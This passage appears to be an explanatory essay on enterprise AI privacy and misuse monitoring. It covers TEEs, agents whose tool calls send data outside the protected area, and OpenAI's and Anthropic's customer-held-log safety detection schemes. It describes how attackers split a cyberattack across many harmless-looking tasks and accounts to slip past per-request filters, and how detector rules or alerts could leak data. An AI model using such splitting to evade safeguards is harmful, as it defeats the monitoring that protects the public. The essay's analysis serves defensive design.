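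Keeping the keys on the device protects the database while nobody is using it. A thief who copied Google's storage, or a court that ordered Google to hand it over, would get encrypted data. But during a session, the software in the TEE can read the memory. If that software leaked data, it could expose months of requests instead of one. The memory stored for a doctor might hold details of many patients, so the hospital has more reason to want an audit of a service with memory than of one without. It should also ask how a new device gets the keys, because whoever controls that step could add their own device.

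### Tool calls

A tool call sends data out by design. If the model summarising the patient's record looks up a drug interaction on an outside website, the site receives the names of the drugs, and perhaps the patient's age or condition if the model included them in the query. The attestation covers the software that sent the query but not the website.

Google promises that no user data leaves the protected area "without explicit user intent or action." That promise is easy to apply when a user presses a button to send a message, but harder when the user gives an agent a general goal and the agent chooses whom to contact. OpenAI's agents, called dots, work continuously on a computer of their own and use the apps the customer connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules for what a dot may do and a separate check before it acts. Such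 a check can stop an obviously wrong action, but the customer then relies on the rules, the system that applies them, and every connected app.

Some of the permitted ways for data to leave are narrow enough for outsiders to verify. For usage statistics, Google processes individual data with open-source software inside TEEs and releases only anonymous totals. A drug lookup could work similarly if the hospital fixed the query format in advance so that the model could fill in only a drug's name. An agent allowed to send any email to anyone has no such limit on what it can disclose.

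### Safety review

AI companies also want to detect misuse. Filters that check one request at a time miss some of it, because a person can spread a cyberattack over many harmless-looking tasks and several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the 30-day retention rule that came with Claude Fable 5. It also mentions criminals who use a business customer's stolen credentials. Such use is hard to detect without watching for unusual behaviour over time.

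That rule was a problem for customers who could not let another company keep their data. OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed an alternative. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's retention rule. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September.

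The two schemes work in broadly the same way:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that uses its own storage, encrypted with the customer's keys.
2. The lab's automated system examines related interactions together. Anthropic's covers a rolling window of recent traffic and looks for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, and of stolen credentials.
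3. If the system finds a suspicious pattern, it sends an alert.
4. The customer's own staff look at the stored conversations and decide what happened.

The companies differ mainly in who receives the alert. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer may share the conversation if it wants to appeal. Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer, but its post doesn't specify what Anthropic receives.

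| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the stored conversations | The customer, through its own storage or its own keys | The customer, if it opts for its own storage and keys |
| Who operates the detection | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who receives the alerts | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer |
| When the lab's staff may read content | When the customer shares it, or when the system flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material | The customer can opt for fully automated review, with no human review by Anthropic required |

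OpenAI's exception for images applies even under zero data retention (ZDR), because US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The three protections in EFS are separate options, so Anthropic's staff might still read flagged conversations from a hospital that moved its logs to its own storage but did not choose fully automated review. Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available later in the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

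Under both schemes, the customer must still let the lab's software read the conversations. The Stack points out that EFS requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Customer-held keys stop the lab's staff from opening the archive directly, but they would not stop the detection software from copying conversations to the lab after decrypting them. The keys also don't let customers check what the software does with the decrypted text, and neither company's announcement describes a way for customers to attest that software.

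OpenAI sells the detection and Private Inference as parts of one package, so it could close this gap by running the detection inside Private Inference and letting customers check both. Until a lab offers something like that, customers must partly take the lab's word that staff can't read prompts. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who thinks such systems are entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying them.

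### Who controls the rules

The customer controls the storage and the investigation, but the lab operates the detector, and neither announcement gives customers a say in the detector's rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the bankers who worked with Anthropic wanted to settle "what automated review can and cannot see", in the words of Scott DePasquale, their group's president. Customers also need to know what the review can send.

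Even an alert without any text reveals something. If the alert has *c* possible categories and *s* levels of severity, and the system may also send no alert, one review can give the lab at most this much information:

bits per review ≤ log₂(*c* × *s* + 1)

With 21 categories and three levels, there are 64 possible outcomes, so the alerts reveal at most six bits if they go out at fixed times and their timing reveals nothing more. Six bits are far too few to carry a patient's record, but a dishonest lab could still learn a diagnosis by writing a rule that raised an alert whenever a record mentioned a particular disease. An honest rule could also leak information, though less. A hospital that treats rare infections might set off the biological weapons category, and OpenAI would learn that something in the hospital's records had triggered it.

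Publishing the rules would let customers check them, but it would also help attackers avoid detection. Instead, an auditor could read the rules in confidence and sign each version, and the service could publish only the list of categories. The customer's software could then reject any unsigned detector, as it would reject unapproved serving code. This would also prevent the lab from quietly adding a category.

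### Whether the operator should keep some view

The best argument for letting the company see something is that the customer may be the attacker, or a thief may have taken over their account. An alert that goes only to the customer is useless in the first case and may be useless in the second. OpenAI's limited signal works better here because OpenAI can suspend the account without reading any prompts. But OpenAI may also suspend a poisons clinic by mistake, because it can't tell a toxicologist's questions from a poisoner's by category alone. A reviewer with the full text usually could, and Anthropic acknowledges that human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.

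When the evidence moves to the customer, the customer also has to investigate it. Gogia observes that zero data retention only shifts the burden of investigation. A large bank has a security team for this, but a small clinic may have nobody who can interpret an alert.

On the other side, others can obtain whatever the company can read. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, the *New York Times* lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats, and the thefts that Dragos uncovered show that intruders want prompts too. Many of Anthropic's customers also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and even a well-meaning outside reviewer would break those rules.

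The safety check could also move inside the TEE. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that preventing misuse may not require anyone to monitor chats if every inference passes through access controls, safety filters and audit logging. Attestation could then prove to the hospital that the filter sends no data out, and to the lab that nobody has removed the filter. A filter that keeps no record of past requests would miss attacks spread over weeks, so it would need an encrypted memory, perhaps similar to Google's. It would also have to link related activity across accounts, which is difficult if each customer holds a separate key.

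When the customer is a hospital with a contract, a known identity and its own security staff, the lab probably needs to see only an alert's category and severity level. The case for letting the lab see more is stronger when anyone with a credit card can open an account for a model capable of serious cyberattacks, because the lab may have no one trustworthy to alert.
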